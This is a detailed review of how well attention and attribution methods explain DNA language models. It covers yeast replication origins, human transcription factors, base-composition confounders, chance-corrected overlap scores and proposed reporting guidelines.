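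On random negatives, DNABERT reached an accuracy of 83% and an AUC of 0.90, and DNABERT-2 reached 81% and 0.82. On the negatives with an ACS, both had an accuracy of 72%, with AUCs of 0.79 and 0.70. (The paper's discussion gives these two AUCs as 0.82 and 0.72, which disagrees with its results tables.) The drop is consistent with the ACS having helped the networks, but Piroozeh and colleagues note that other differences between the two sets may also contribute. AT content could be one of them, because stretches chosen for an AT-rich motif are probably richer in A and T than random stretches, which would make composition less useful too.

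### The motif at DNABERT's attention peaks

To find out what DNABERT had learned, the researchers used the attention from the token whose final state feeds the classifier. They converted this attention into a score for each base, took up to four of the highest peaks in every correctly classified origin, and cut out 20 bases around each peak. They then searched these fragments for a shared pattern using MEME, the motif finder that Dey also used.

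The explanation for the network trained on random negatives looks very plausible. In fragments from the test set, MEME found the pattern TTTTTWTTTATRTTT, whose last ten letters fit the first ten positions of the ACS exactly. The pattern from the training set, TATATTTATRTWTWT, lines up with all eleven positions but is less specific at one. The E-values, which are the number of equally strong patterns expected by chance, were about 3 in a million for the test set and far lower for the training set.

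There is also some evidence, beyond the resemblance, that the peaks reflect what the network learned. When the team applied the same procedure to the network trained against negatives with an ACS, the fragments gave ATATATATATATDTA (D means any base but C) instead of the ACS. Earlier work had linked this alternating pattern to origins between genes. Every origin in this second set contains an ACS match, so a procedure that only picked up the most conspicuous motif in origin DNA should have found the ACS both times.

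However, attention is not the same as attribution, and *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers evaluate explanations of genomic models, also treats the two separately. An attention peak on the ACS doesn't measure how far the prediction would fall without it. The choice of method is another reason for some caution. DNABERT's built-in motif finder had returned patterns that only partly resembled the ACS, or AT-rich flanking DNA, with unstable lengths and p-values. The researchers then developed their own procedure. They had technical reasons, but they knew the expected answer in advance, and this may have influenced which method looked satisfactory.

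### Shuffled origins as negatives

For the most informative test of the trained DNABERT network, Piroozeh and colleagues kept the origins in each test set and replaced the negatives with copies of those origins whose bases they had shuffled. A shuffled copy has exactly the same number of each base as the original, so the network cannot use composition to tell them apart. In a second version, they cut each origin into blocks of five bases and shuffled the blocks. This nearly always breaks up an 11-base ACS, which always spans three blocks, but it preserves about 40% of the four-base words that DNABERT reads.

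For comparison, the last two rows of the table come from an earlier workshop poster, *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S.cerevisiae using attention-based motif discovery* (2025), in which Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues trained DNABERT on shuffled negatives from the start.

| Negatives in training | Negatives in testing | DNABERT's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random genome | Random genome | 0.90 |
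| Random genome | Shuffled origins | 0.69 |
| Random genome | Origins shuffled in blocks | 0.68 |
| Genome with an ACS match | Genome with an ACS match | 0.79 |
| Genome with an ACS match | Shuffled origins | 0.81 |
| Genome with an ACS match | Origins shuffled in blocks | 0.81 |
| Shuffled origins | Shuffled origins | 0.96 |
| Origins shuffled in blocks | Origins shuffled in blocks | 0.86 |

The network trained on random negatives ranks a randomly chosen origin above a random negative 90% of the time, but above a shuffled origin only 69% of the time. Piroozeh and colleagues conclude that differences in composition contributed substantially to its original performance. This seems right, since the drop of 0.21 is about five times the standard deviation across the seven splits. This is the same network whose attention peaks gave the ACS. The 0.96 in the table shows that 325 origins are enough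 for DNABERT to learn to use the order of the bases when composition doesn't help, but it mostly didn't learn to do so when trained on random negatives.

These numbers cannot be turned into exact shares for motif and composition. A shuffled origin is still AT-rich, so near matches to the ACS arise in it by chance. For example, 500 independent bases with a GC content of 30% would contain about one stretch that differs from the 11-base ACS at a single position, counting both strands. Even a network that relied heavily on the motif would sometimes mistake such a sequence for an origin, so the fall to 0.69 may overstate the role of composition. However, the remaining 0.19 above chance is not all due to the ACS. Shuffling single bases also breaks up runs of A and other short words that are common in origins, and the network may respond to those. Shuffled sequences are also unlike anything in the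 network's training data, which could raise or lower the result.

The researchers read the further drop from 0.69 to 0.68 with blocks as a sign that local sequence patterns matter. The standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.05, so a difference of 0.01 can't support that.

More surprisingly, the network trained on negatives with an ACS did worse on its own test set but much better when the negatives were shuffled origins, with an AUC of 0.81. Because the motif no longer separated origins from negatives in training, the network apparently learned other features that depend on the order of the bases. Keeping five-base blocks intact during shuffling didn't make the negatives any harder for it, so much of what it uses probably extends over more than five bases. But the experiment can't show that matching the motif was the cause, because the ACS-containing negatives may also have been closer to the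 origins in AT content, and that alone could have forced the network to learn something else.

### Removing the ACS from DNABERT-2's input

DNABERT-2's attention maps had no clear peaks, so the researchers could not extract a motif from them and instead tested the network by changing its input. In the first experiment, they removed the ACS matches from origins, extended the sequences back to their original length, and reran the network. Only 10% of the sequences it had classified as origins changed class, and the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.77.

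This motif ablation is direct evidence that most of DNABERT-2's positive predictions stay positive without a recognisable ACS. But the 10% is a poor measure of how much the motif contributes, because it counts only predictions that cross the cut-off. The GC-rich sequence in the constructed model would also have kept its classification. The drop in AUC is more informative, but it is modest and not much larger than the standard deviation of 0.03 across splits.

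The removal may also have been incomplete. Most origins contain several imperfect matches to the ACS, according to *Where and when to start*, and the best match is not always the one that ORC uses. The researchers removed the matches that HOMER identified, so weaker copies could have remained. A useful control would be to remove equally long AT-rich pieces from elsewhere in the same origins. If that also lowered the AUC by 0.05, even the small effect of removing the ACS would not be specific to it.

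A larger problem is that the motif and the ablation result come from different networks. DNABERT gave the ACS-like pattern, but it was DNABERT-2 whose performance held up when the ACS was removed. The two results therefore don't show that a single network displayed the motif without relying on it. The networks used different tokens and different pretraining data (the human genome for DNABERT, and several species including yeast for DNABERT-2), and their AUCs on random negatives differed by 0.08. The case against a motif-based reading of DNABERT rests on the shuffled origins.

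### Token order and AT-rich tokens

In the second experiment on DNABERT-2, the researchers shuffled the tokens in each sequence. The network still identified every origin it had identified before. Piroozeh and colleagues infer that when the signals for an origin are strong, the network relies only on which tokens are present.

Shuffling reduced the number of negatives the network classified correctly from 44 of 65 to 26, averaged over seven shuffles. The paper calls this a 30% decrease, but the drop is 41% of the original 44, or 28% of all 65 negatives. False positives rose from 21 to 39, which is 60% of the negatives. Shuffling therefore pushes sequences in general towards the origin class, and some origins may have kept their classification because of this push, not because the network ignores order. The AUC is less sensitive to such a shift. It fell only from 0.82 to 0.75, so the network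 kept most of its ability to rank origins above negatives without the order of the tokens.

Token shuffling does not fully separate motif from composition either, because a single token can contain much of a motif. For example, the DNABERT-2 token TATAAAA matches seven consecutive positions of the ACS on the opposite strand. Shuffling moves this token but leaves it intact.

TATAAAA is also among the tokens that contributed most to origin predictions. The researchers identified these tokens with SHAP, which replaces parts of the input with background examples and averages the effect on the output. They ran it 30 times and counted how often each token was among the 50 with the highest scores. A stretch of eight As ranked first, appearing in the top 50 in 20 of the 30 runs. The published list of 16 tokens consists mostly of stretches of A or T and alternating TATATA. Piroozeh and colleagues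 describe all 16 as rich in A and T, but GTGTGTG, which ranks third, is not. The background was the full training set, half of it random genomic DNA, so a general preference for A and T could show up in the scores. Using shuffled copies of each origin as the background would have cancelled out much of that preference.

The researchers then combined several features into an "AT-index": the fraction of A and T, the longest run of A and T, alternating runs, and the frequency of AT-rich patterns suggested by the SHAP results. The index averaged 0.61 for correctly classified origins and −0.45 for correctly classified negatives. They report a Cliff's delta of 0.87 between the two groups, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.94. An index with no special term for the ACS thus nearly reproduces the network's correct decisions. However, this figure is inflated because the comparison leaves out every sequence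 the network got wrong, and because the researchers chose some of the index's features after seeing which tokens scored highly. The negatives that became false positives after shuffling averaged −0.17, between the other two groups, but did not differ significantly from the remaining negatives (p = 0.14).

### Is AT-richness a confounder or part of the mechanism?

AT content probably has some role in yeast replication, so calling it a confounder can be misleading. *Genome-wide identification and characterization of replication origins by deep sequencing* lists two sequence features that matter for an origin, the ACS and a broader region of 200 to 300 bases that appears to keep the DNA free of nucleosomes, the protein spools around which cells wrap most of their DNA. AT-rich sequences tend to exclude nucleosomes. *Nucleosome-directed replication origin licensing independent of a consensus DNA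 sequence* found ORC at sites without a consensus ACS, and these too contained nucleosome-free stretches.

The evidence is clearer in fission yeast, a distant relative. Masuda, Renard-Guillet and colleagues (2020), in *Bioinformatical dissection of fission yeast DNA replication origins*, found two similar but independent features at its efficient origins. A motif of at least 15 bases with stretches of A was associated with ORC binding, and an AT-rich region of a few hundred bases was associated with MCM loading. A network that responded to overall AT content in this species would be using a feature of real origins, even if it had not learned the motif.

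The budding yeast networks could do well without learning anything specific to replication, just by separating the DNA between genes from the DNA inside them. Origins and nucleosome-free regions both lie mostly between genes, where DNA is richer in A and T. Random negatives fall mostly inside genes, because genes fill most of the yeast genome. According to the nucleosome study, the genome has four to five thousand nucleosome-free regions but fewer than 300 ORC binding sites. If a network accepted most nucleosome-free regions as origins, the great majority of its predicted origins would be wrong. A test set with equal numbers of origins and random negatives would hardly reveal this.

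Some of the negatives may also contain weak origins, so some of the networks' false positives could be correct. Foss and colleagues mapped MCM's positions on yeast DNA and found signs of replication at about 1,600 sites, roughly three times the usual count, though cells rarely use the weaker ones. If the extra 1,100 sites were spread evenly over 12 million bases, about 15 of the 325 random negatives would contain one. The share is probably higher among the negatives with an ACS, because ACS matches tend to flank these sites. Such mislabeling would lower the measured accuracy on both sets of negatives, but it doesn't explain why DNABERT distinguishes poorly between an origin and a shuffled version of the same bases.

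### Human origins and the length of the sequence

Piroozeh and colleagues also applied DNABERT to human origins from K562, a leukaemia cell line, and found a much cruder confounder, sequence length. The data came from *Accurate Identification of DNA Replication Origin* (Dao, Lv and colleagues, 2022), which used non-origin sequences of 800 to 1,000 bases, while most of its origins had between 100 and 800. The origins also came only in certain lengths, such as 99, 199 or 299 bases, whereas the non-origin sequences varied much more in length. A network can use these differences without reading the bases, because it sees where each sequence ends.

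On sequences shorter than 512 bases, DNABERT reached an accuracy of 0.996 and an AUC of 0.997. The researchers then cut new negatives from longer non-origin sequences to match the origins' lengths, and retrained the network. Accuracy fell to 0.894, which raised errors from 4 to 106 per 1,000 sequences, and the AUC fell to 0.956. Holding out whole chromosomes had not exposed the problem, because the lengths differed in the same way on every chromosome. The results were similar to those with random splits, both before and after length matching.

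Matching sequences by length doesn't remove differences in base composition. Yin, Lai and Gao (2023), in *Unveiling human origins of replication using deep learning*, used the same benchmark and found that most human origins have a GC content of 50 to 60%, compared with 30 to 50% for random human DNA. The input to their network is a set of numbers calculated from the counts of single bases and of two- and three-base words, rather than the sequence itself, yet the network reached an AUC of 0.96 on K562. That is about as good as DNABERT after length matching, although differences in length may have helped Yin's network. Yin and colleagues also evolved artificial sequences to score higher on a version of the network trained on three cell lines. Sequences that started as all A settled at 50 to 60% GC.

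For the length-matched network, the attention peaks gave a G-rich motif, which became richer in G as the researchers restricted the search to the highest peaks. They consider this consistent with earlier reports that human origins often lie in GC-rich regions and near G-quadruplexes, four-stranded structures that can form where DNA has several runs of G. But *The Origin Recognition Complex* explains that human ORC has no known consensus sequence, so there is none to compare the motif with. A network that merely favoured G and C could also produce a G-rich pattern, just as chance runs produced an SP1-like motif in the constructed example. The E-value, below $10^{-300}$, shows only that the pattern is not an accident of sampling.

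Piroozeh and colleagues report no simple baseline for yeast. A regression on AT content alone would show how much of DNABERT's 0.90 requires a language model. Pfuderer, Berkemeier and colleagues made a similar comparison in *A genome language model for mapping DNA replication origins* (2026). They trained DNABERT-2 on a different set of human origins, using 2,000-base sequences and matching half of the negatives in GC content. The network reached an AUC of 0.96, while a logistic regression that used only GC content and the number of G-quadruplex motifs reached 0.89 on the same test data. Two numbers per sequence were therefore enough for most of the performance, but the network did learn something more.

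## Five human transcription factors and five explanation methods

The yeast results come from a few networks that one team examined closely. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Zhou, Huang and Li scored maps from five explanation methods across whole test sets for five human transcription factors. For two of them, SP1 and TBP, the typical map missed the binding site almost completely. Individual maps that did show the site were still easy to find, so a researcher could have published a convincing figure for either factor.

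### How 3,575 papers checked their explanations

Zhou, Huang and Li first surveyed 3,575 genomics papers. In 86% of them, the researchers used only one explanation method. In nearly half, they relied on visual inspection, judging by eye whether a map made sense. In only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, did they test an explanation in the laboratory. Most papers included one to three successful examples.

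A version of Google's Gemini language model extracted these data from the full texts and then checked its answers in a second pass. One of the researchers also labelled 100 random papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time on average. That agreement is high enough to support the 86% figure. The 2.81% figure is less certain, because a sample of 100 would contain only about three papers with laboratory tests, and the model's 4% error rate on the type of validation is larger than that figure.

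The counting rules, if anything, favored the papers. Comparing a pattern with a database such as JASPAR counted as validation, although a chance run of Gs and Cs can pass that check. An unexpected feature highlighted in a map did not count as a failure if the researchers presented it as a possible discovery.

Explainable AI research in general has a similar problem. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 312 conference papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three supported the method only with anecdotal evidence.

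### The factors, the networks and the annotated sites

The five factors were meant to vary in difficulty. CTCF and MAX were the easy cases, with long motifs and strong signals. SP1 and TBP tested whether composition interferes, because SP1 prefers GC-rich sites and TBP prefers AT-rich ones. GATA1 tested resolution, because its motif is short and variable.

Zhou, Huang and Li fine-tuned three pretrained DNA models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and NTv3, for each factor. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (Han and Kim, 2026), which later corrected the results for chance, gives the input length as 512 bases. The negatives matched the positives in chromosome and length, but the description does not mention matching them in GC content.

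| Factor | Chosen as | Accuracy of HyenaDNA | Accuracy of NTv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Easy case | 91.6% | 95.0% |
| MAX | Easy case | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| SP1 | Composition test, GC-rich | 79.0% | 87.2% |
| TBP | Composition test, AT-rich | 79.7% | 85.3% |
| GATA1 | Resolution test | 91.5% | 94.1% |

DNABERT-2 was weaker, reaching about 80% on CTCF and TBP but only 58.7% on MAX, which is close to chance if the two classes were the same size. Its maps for MAX, supposedly an easy case, therefore explain a network that had learned very little about that factor.

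The five explanation methods were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian. LIME makes many altered copies of an input, runs the network on them, fits a linear model to the results and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. The categorical Jacobian, developed for protein language models, changes each letter in turn and records the effect on the model's predictions at the other positions.

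The correct answers came from UniBind, a database of binding sites. Riudavets Puig, Boddie and colleagues (2021) explain in *UniBind* that these sites are predictions, so Zhou, Huang and Li overstate a little when they treat them as experimentally validated. The UniBind software adjusts a weight matrix from JASPAR to separate the peaks of a ChIP-seq experiment from random sequences as well as possible, then keeps sites that score highly on the matrix and lie close to the summit of a peak. The adjusted matrix could pick up some of the difference in GC content between peaks and random sequences, although the stricter version of the database drops experiments whose adjusted motif no longer resembles the known one.

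The sites are still much better than those found by a plain scan of the genome. Riudavets Puig and colleagues found that they are more conserved than sites predicted from weight matrices alone, which suggests that many of them matter to the organism. But every annotated site resembles the motif by construction, so agreement with UniBind can show that a map is plausible but not that it is faithful. If a network relied on a second, unannotated copy of the motif in the same sequence, a correct map would count as a miss.

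### Agreement between the methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, drew attention to the fact that explanation methods often contradict each other about the same prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li measured this in two ways. The first was the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order in which two methods rank all the positions of a sequence. The second was the Jaccard similarity of the two methods' top 20 positions, the sets $A$ and $B$:

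$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two methods share 5 of their top 20 positions, $J$ is 5/35, or 0.14.

The rank correlations between methods were below 0.4, and agreement was low across networks and factors. DNABERT-2's multi-base tokens can't fully explain this, because agreement was also low for HyenaDNA, which reads DNA one base at a time. Some of the disagreement is legitimate, because the methods measure different things and two correct maps can rank the same bases differently.

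Two maps can agree about the motif and still have a low rank correlation, because nearly all the positions lie outside the binding site. Suppose both maps give their highest scores to the same 15 bases of a site and rank the other 497 positions at random. Their rank correlation would be only about 0.09, but their top-20 similarity would be about 0.6.

Composition has the opposite effect. If two maps of a sequence with 60% GC score every G and C above every A and T but are otherwise random, their rank correlation will be about 0.72 and their top-20 similarity only about 0.03. If the networks for SP1 and TBP only counted Gs and Cs, and all five methods showed this accurately base by base, we would expect rank correlations well above 0.4. The low values are therefore some evidence against the simplest version of the composition explanation. They don't rule out a composition explanation, because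 the maps are noisy and a network could respond to CpGs or other short sequences instead of single bases.

### Deletion and insertion curves

To test faithfulness, Zhou, Huang and Li masked the positions that a map scored highest, a few at a time, and reran the network. If the map is faithful, the prediction should fall quickly, so the area under this deletion curve should be small. Insertion works the other way round. It starts from a masked sequence and restores the highest-scoring positions first, and a faithful map should give a large area. (Neither area is the AUC that measures a network's accuracy.)

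Zhou, Huang and Li conclude that the explanations only weakly reflected what the networks did. Han and Kim describe the deletion areas for SP1 and TBP as clustered near the maximum, which means that masking the supposedly important positions barely lowered the predictions.

One possible reason is that the maps were wrong. Another is that the networks relied on composition, which spreads the evidence over the whole sequence, so that even a perfect map does poorly on this test. In the constructed model with a GC content of 0.60 and no motif term, the predicted probability starts at 73%. Masking the ten highest-scoring bases, all of them G or C, lowers it to 55%. Masking ten random bases, about six of them G or C, lowers it to 63%, a difference of only 8 percentage points. With the motif term and an intact motif, the probability starts at 95%. Masking the ten motif bases lowers it to 63%, while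 masking ten random bases outside the motif lowers it to 93%, a difference of 30 points.

### Overlap with the annotated site

The third measure, which Zhou, Huang and Li call Perception, tests whether a map points to the annotated site. As Han and Kim describe it, one finds the stretch of the same length as the site that has the highest total score, and calculates what fraction of the site it covers. For a 15-base site, a stretch that is off by three bases covers 12 of the 15, giving a Perception of 0.8.

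The overlap was good for CTCF and MAX, lower for GATA1 and close to zero for SP1 and TBP. Han and Kim's readings from the published plot imply overlaps of roughly 0.6 for CTCF, 0.3 for both MAX and GATA1, and 0.05 for SP1 and TBP. SP1 and TBP are far below the other three, but MAX and GATA1 are so similar that it is hard to see why one should count as an easy case and the other as a failure of resolution.

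### How selection produces a plausible figure

Zhou, Huang and Li illustrate the problem with two LIME maps, one where the high scores line up precisely with the annotated site and another where they all lie outside it. For most of the factors, failures like the second map were far more common than successes, but papers usually print only the successes.

A method that ignores the sequence can still produce some maps that look right by chance. If it marks a random stretch of 15 bases in each 512-base input, the stretch can start at 498 positions. At 15 of these, it covers at least half of a given 15-base site, so about 3% of the maps would look reasonably good. Among 1,000 test sequences, there would be about 30 such maps, including about two that mark the site exactly. A paper that shows one to three examples could take them all from these 30.

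The odds are probably better for SP1. If a network's predictions rise with G and C content, its highest attribution peaks will fall where those bases cluster, and some of these clusters will be SP1 sites. The figure would then show the right motif in the right place, and those bases would in fact have raised the prediction.

A researcher who tries five methods on three networks has 15 maps of each sequence to choose from. If all 15 were random and independent, at least one would cover half the site in about 37% of sequences. *X Hacking* (2024) describes a related risk with automated tools that train many models. Among models that predict about equally well, a user can find one whose explanation supports a conclusion they had already reached, whether or not they intended to.

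Researchers can cherry-pick results without being dishonest. Chen and colleagues had already listed cherry-picking among the common pitfalls in computational biology, and they think it usually happens because researchers want to show their best examples. They recommend calculating statistics over the whole dataset. They praise the team that developed BPNet, a network that predicts binding at single-base resolution, for reporting all 51 motifs it found and justifying which ones it kept.

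Checking a published map does not reveal the selection either. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations of the form "the outcome would have been different if this input had changed". Many such explanations can be valid for one decision, so an auditor who reproduces the reported one still can't rule out that the provider withheld others. Similarly, anyone who reruns the code for a published attribution map should get the same map, however unusual the sequence it shows.

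### Was composition the reason?

Zhou, Huang and Li interpret the near-zero overlap for SP1 and TBP as a sign that background composition confounds the explanations. This is plausible because they don't report matching the negatives in GC content, so a network could have separated many positives from negatives without finding the site.

But the overlap scores don't test this reading. They show that the highest attribution scores rarely fell on the annotated sites, but not what the networks used instead. SP1 and TBP often bind at promoters, so a network could recognise promoters by the motifs of other factors, and the overlap would still be near zero. The networks may also have used the annotated sites without the maps showing it. Nauta and colleagues make the general point that when an explanation looks wrong, visual inspection can't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation.

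Using a different check can also reverse the conclusion. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations of the Transformer-based Genome Language Model DNABERT-2*, Kurth, Yanez Sarmiento and Renard (2026) fine-tuned the same model to distinguish human promoters without a TATA box (the AT-rich site that TBP prefers) from random coding DNA, and it reached 94% accuracy. They made maps with AttnLRP, which passes the prediction back through the network's layers, and extracted patterns with TF-MoDISco. Every pattern matched a known motif.

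The patterns for the promoters were what Kurth and colleagues call GC-boxes, areas with many Gs and Cs. Average GC content was 62% in the promoters and 48% in the coding DNA, and Kurth and colleagues take the patterns as a sign that the network tells promoters from coding DNA by GC-rich regions. They warn that matches to known motifs can be spurious. As in the constructed example, a network that only counts Gs and Cs could also pass this check. It would do badly on the overlap measure, where only one location per sequence counts as correct.

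One of their tests is evidence against the network simply counting Gs and Cs. Its predictions fell when they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with the complementary bases. This swaps G with C and A with T, which leaves the GC content unchanged, so something else must have caused the fall. It could still have been a simple feature such as the number of CpGs, which can change because the swap turns each CG into GC.

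### The seven guidelines

Zhou, Huang and Li propose guidelines modelled on clinical trials, where researchers have to report adverse events along with successes.

| Guideline | What it asks of researchers |
|---|---|
| G1 | Use at least three explanation methods of different kinds and measure how well they agree. |
| G2 | Compare the scores with random ones, and consider making maps of shuffled sequences. |
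| G3 | Set numerical criteria before looking at the explanations. |
| G4 | Report results for all test sequences, and say how any examples were selected. |
| G5 | Mask or keep the high-scoring positions, and compare the effect with random masking. |
| G6 | Repeat the evaluation across confidence levels, GC-rich and AT-rich sequences, and types of regulatory DNA. |
| G7 | In laboratory tests, sample targets across the whole range of scores, register them in advance and report every result. |

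They consider G1 to G4 mandatory for every study that reports explanations. G5 and G6 need more computation, and G7 needs a laboratory.

G4 directly addresses selective reporting, and it matters more when researchers follow G1, because using more methods gives them more maps to choose from. G1 also doesn't specify what to do when the methods conflict. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often encountered such conflicts. In 86% of the responses to a second study with 24 participants, the participant either applied an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Agreement between methods doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In the constructed model, mutagenesis and integrated gradients would both rank the motif first, although composition contributes twice as much to the prediction.

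Zhou, Huang and Li did not fully follow G2 themselves. Han and Kim point out that the three reported the overlap scores without a random baseline or a shuffled control. G2 comes closest of the seven guidelines to a test of composition because it includes shuffled sequences, but it calls only for maps of them. Examining the network's predictions for those sequences as well, as Piroozeh and colleagues did with yeast origins, would be more informative.

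Under the recommended workflow, researchers also stop if the methods strongly disagree or perform close to chance, since the explanations are then probably unreliable. Stopping would prevent some bad claims about biology, but for SP1 it would end the investigation too early. NTv3 classified 87% of the SP1 sequences correctly while the typical map missed the annotated site, so the next step should be to find out what the network was using.

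### Replies to objections

Zhou, Huang and Li argue that mathematical guarantees, such as the completeness of integrated gradients, are no reason to test a method less, because they concern the arithmetic of the scores and don't ensure that the method finds meaningful biology. They are right that methods with good guarantees can still disagree. They also complain that a method can satisfy every axiom and still highlight a spurious correlation that the model has learned, but a faithful map should highlight such a correlation.

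A second objection is that an expert can judge whether a map makes sense. Zhou, Huang and Li answer that experts notice the maps that fit their expectations and tend to dismiss the others as noise. An expert may also overlook a peak that lies near the binding site but not on it. Even a perfect match could be a coincidence and have little to do with how the network reached its prediction. These are good reasons not to rely on inspection alone, but an expert can still spot errors that no one thought to measure, such as a peak on leftover laboratory DNA.

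They also consider two alternatives to their proposal. General benchmarks for explanation methods don't include difficulties specific to DNA, such as short motifs in long sequences with uneven base composition. Laboratory experiments give the strongest evidence, but they are expensive, and researchers who test only their most confident predictions never learn how often their other predictions fail.

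Zhou, Huang and Li argue that GC content, the frequencies of dinucleotides (pairs of adjacent bases) and positional biases can all predict a label well without being the mechanism. This is their reply to the last objection, that an accurate network must have learned real biology, so its explanations should show it. Their results fit this argument, since NTv3 was nearly as accurate on SP1 as on MAX, although the overlap with the annotated site was far lower for SP1. They also say that a network exploiting such a shortcut would produce maps that highlight it. That is true of some networks, but not of the constructed model, whose mutagenesis map shows a clear motif.

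## A re-analysis of the same five factors: was there a motif to find?

A map that misses the binding site of SP1 or TBP could be wrong, or it could correctly show that the network doesn't use the site. In September 2026 Han and Kim tried to find out which by training new networks on the same five factors, this time using negatives with the same GC content as the positives. The new maps missed the SP1 and TBP sites too. But the networks gave high scores to shuffled sequences, and simple counts of short words came fairly close to the networks' performance. Han and Kim conclude that the maps did not fail, because the networks could do the task without the motif. They have fairly strong evidence about the networks, but less evidence that the maps were right.

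### The new networks and their negatives

Han and Kim fine-tuned HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 separately for each factor, on 512-base windows around binding sites from UniBind. To choose the negatives, they sorted the positives into GC-content bins 0.02 wide and drew stretches of the genome until the negatives filled the same bins. The average GC content of the two classes then differed by only 0.006 to 0.021. A classifier that used GC content alone reached an AUC of 0.522 to 0.569, barely better than guessing.

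The networks did well on all five factors, with AUCs from 0.90 for TBP to 0.98 for GATA1 for HyenaDNA, and from 0.94 to 0.98 for DNABERT-2. DNABERT-2 reached 0.95 for MAX, whereas the version in the original audit had hardly learned the task. Han and Kim made all their maps with integrated gradients, one of the audit's five methods. They did not retrain NTv3, the network whose overlap scores Zhou, Huang and Li had highlighted.

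### How much overlap to expect by chance

Han and Kim call the audit's overlap score "recovery". It is the share of the annotated site that a map's best stretch covers. Even a map that doesn't depend on the sequence will sometimes overlap the site, so a recovery of 0.05 could be due to chance.

Suppose the site has $L$ bases and the window has $N$. A stretch of $L$ bases can start at $N-L+1$ positions. It covers all $L$ bases of the site from one of these, $L-1$ bases if it is off by one in either direction, and so on down to a single base. The sum over all positions is

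$$L + 2\,[(L-1) + (L-2) + \dots + 1] = L^2.$$

Dividing by the number of positions gives the average number of bases covered, and dividing by $L$ turns that into a fraction:

$$\pi_0 = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{L^2}{N-L+1} = \frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

The sum is exact if the site is at least $L-1$ bases from both ends of the window. Han and Kim's simulations agreed with the formula to within 2.6%. CTCF's annotated sites have 19 bases, so its chance level is 19/494, or 0.0385. MAX's sites have 10 bases, so its chance level is 10/503, or 0.0199. On average, a random map's recovery is therefore almost twice as high for CTCF as for MAX. Across 268 factors in UniBind, with sites of 6 to 21 bases, the chance level ranges from 0.0118 to 0.0427.

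Real sites also cluster near the middle of the window, because researchers usually centre the windows on the summits of ChIP-seq peaks. A map that always favoured the middle would beat the uniform chance level without reading a single base. Han and Kim therefore simulated a second, positional chance level from the actual positions of the sites, and used it to correct the recovery $s$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

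The corrected score is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect map. For CTCF, the recovery was 0.586 and the positional chance level was 0.0697, so the corrected score is (0.586 − 0.0697)/(1 − 0.0697) = 0.555.

| Factor | Site length | Uniform chance | Positional chance | Recovery | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 19 | 0.0385 | 0.0697 | 0.586 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 11 | 0.0219 | 0.0443 | 0.502 | 0.479 |
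| MAX | 10 | 0.0199 | 0.0364 | 0.339 | 0.314 |
| SP1 | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0478 | 0.009 | −0.041 |
| TBP | 15 | 0.0301 | 0.0531 | 0.013 | −0.042 |

Han and Kim give two conflicting sources for these recoveries. They first present them as measurements on their own networks, but in a later caption and in their list of limitations they describe them as readings from the audit's published plot. The first account is almost certainly correct, because the same values, to three decimals, appear among the results for their own networks, and their readings from the plot imply a recovery of about 0.29 for GATA1, not 0.502.

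It makes sense to treat the negative scores for SP1 and TBP as uninformative, as Han and Kim do, rather than as evidence that the maps avoid the sites. SP1's held-out set contains only 65 annotated positives, so a recovery of 0.009 is equivalent to finding about half of one site in total, where chance would predict about three.

For the other factors, individual sequences tend to score near 0 or near 1, so CTCF's average of 0.586 means that the map highlights the site in somewhat more than half of the sequences and misses it in most of the rest.

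The audit classified MAX as an easy case and GATA1 as a failure of resolution. Han and Kim argue that chance correction overturns this classification, but GATA1 is ahead of MAX in the table before any correction, so the new order comes from the new networks. GATA1 was a doubtful test of very short motifs anyway, since all its annotated sites are 11 bases long and MAX's are 10. The correction is more useful for the lowest scores, where it shows that the audit's recoveries of about 0.05 for SP1 and TBP were no better than a guess based on position.

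The method of correcting for chance also matters. As a cross-check, Han and Kim divide the audit's recoveries by the uniform chance level and get 15.3 for CTCF and 15.4 for MAX. The maps are not equally good despite these similar scores, because a perfect map would score 26 for CTCF and 50 for MAX.

The same reasoning applies to agreement between methods. Two random sets of 20 positions in a 512-base window have an expected Jaccard similarity of 0.020. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, the best-matched pair in *Position*, reached 0.494, about 25 times the chance level, although Zhou, Huang and Li present this as a sign of disagreement because the two methods share fewer than half of their combined top positions.

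### Shuffled positives and random sequences

Han and Kim used what they call a composition screen to test whether the networks needed the motif at all. They ran the networks on dinucleotide shuffles of the positives, which break up nearly all the binding sites. If the shuffled copies score as high as the originals, the network's output doesn't depend on the motif. They also tried sequences in which all four bases were equally likely at every position.

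| Factor | Output for true positives | Output for random sequences | Shuffled positives minus negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.797 | 0.303 | 0.238 |
| GATA1 | 0.950 | 0.718 | 0.420 |
| MAX | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.694 |
| SP1 | 0.917 | 0.946 | 0.635 |
| TBP | 0.745 | 0.983 | 0.724 |

The last column compares the shuffled copies with the negatives rather than with the originals, but it still sets a lower limit on the average output for the shuffled copies. No output can be below 0, so the shuffled TBP positives must have averaged at least 0.724. The intact sequences averaged 0.745, so if the same network produced both numbers, breaking up the sites lowered its average output by at most 0.021.

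The random sequences scored even higher than the real ones for TBP and SP1. Chance copies of the motif can't be the main reason, because SP1's core, GGGCGG, would occur on either strand in only about 22% of random sequences of this length, yet the average output was 0.946. However, random sequences are unlike any DNA the networks were trained on, so the outputs for them may be somewhat arbitrary. GATA1's network also gave them 0.718. The shuffled positives are the better test because they are closer to real DNA.

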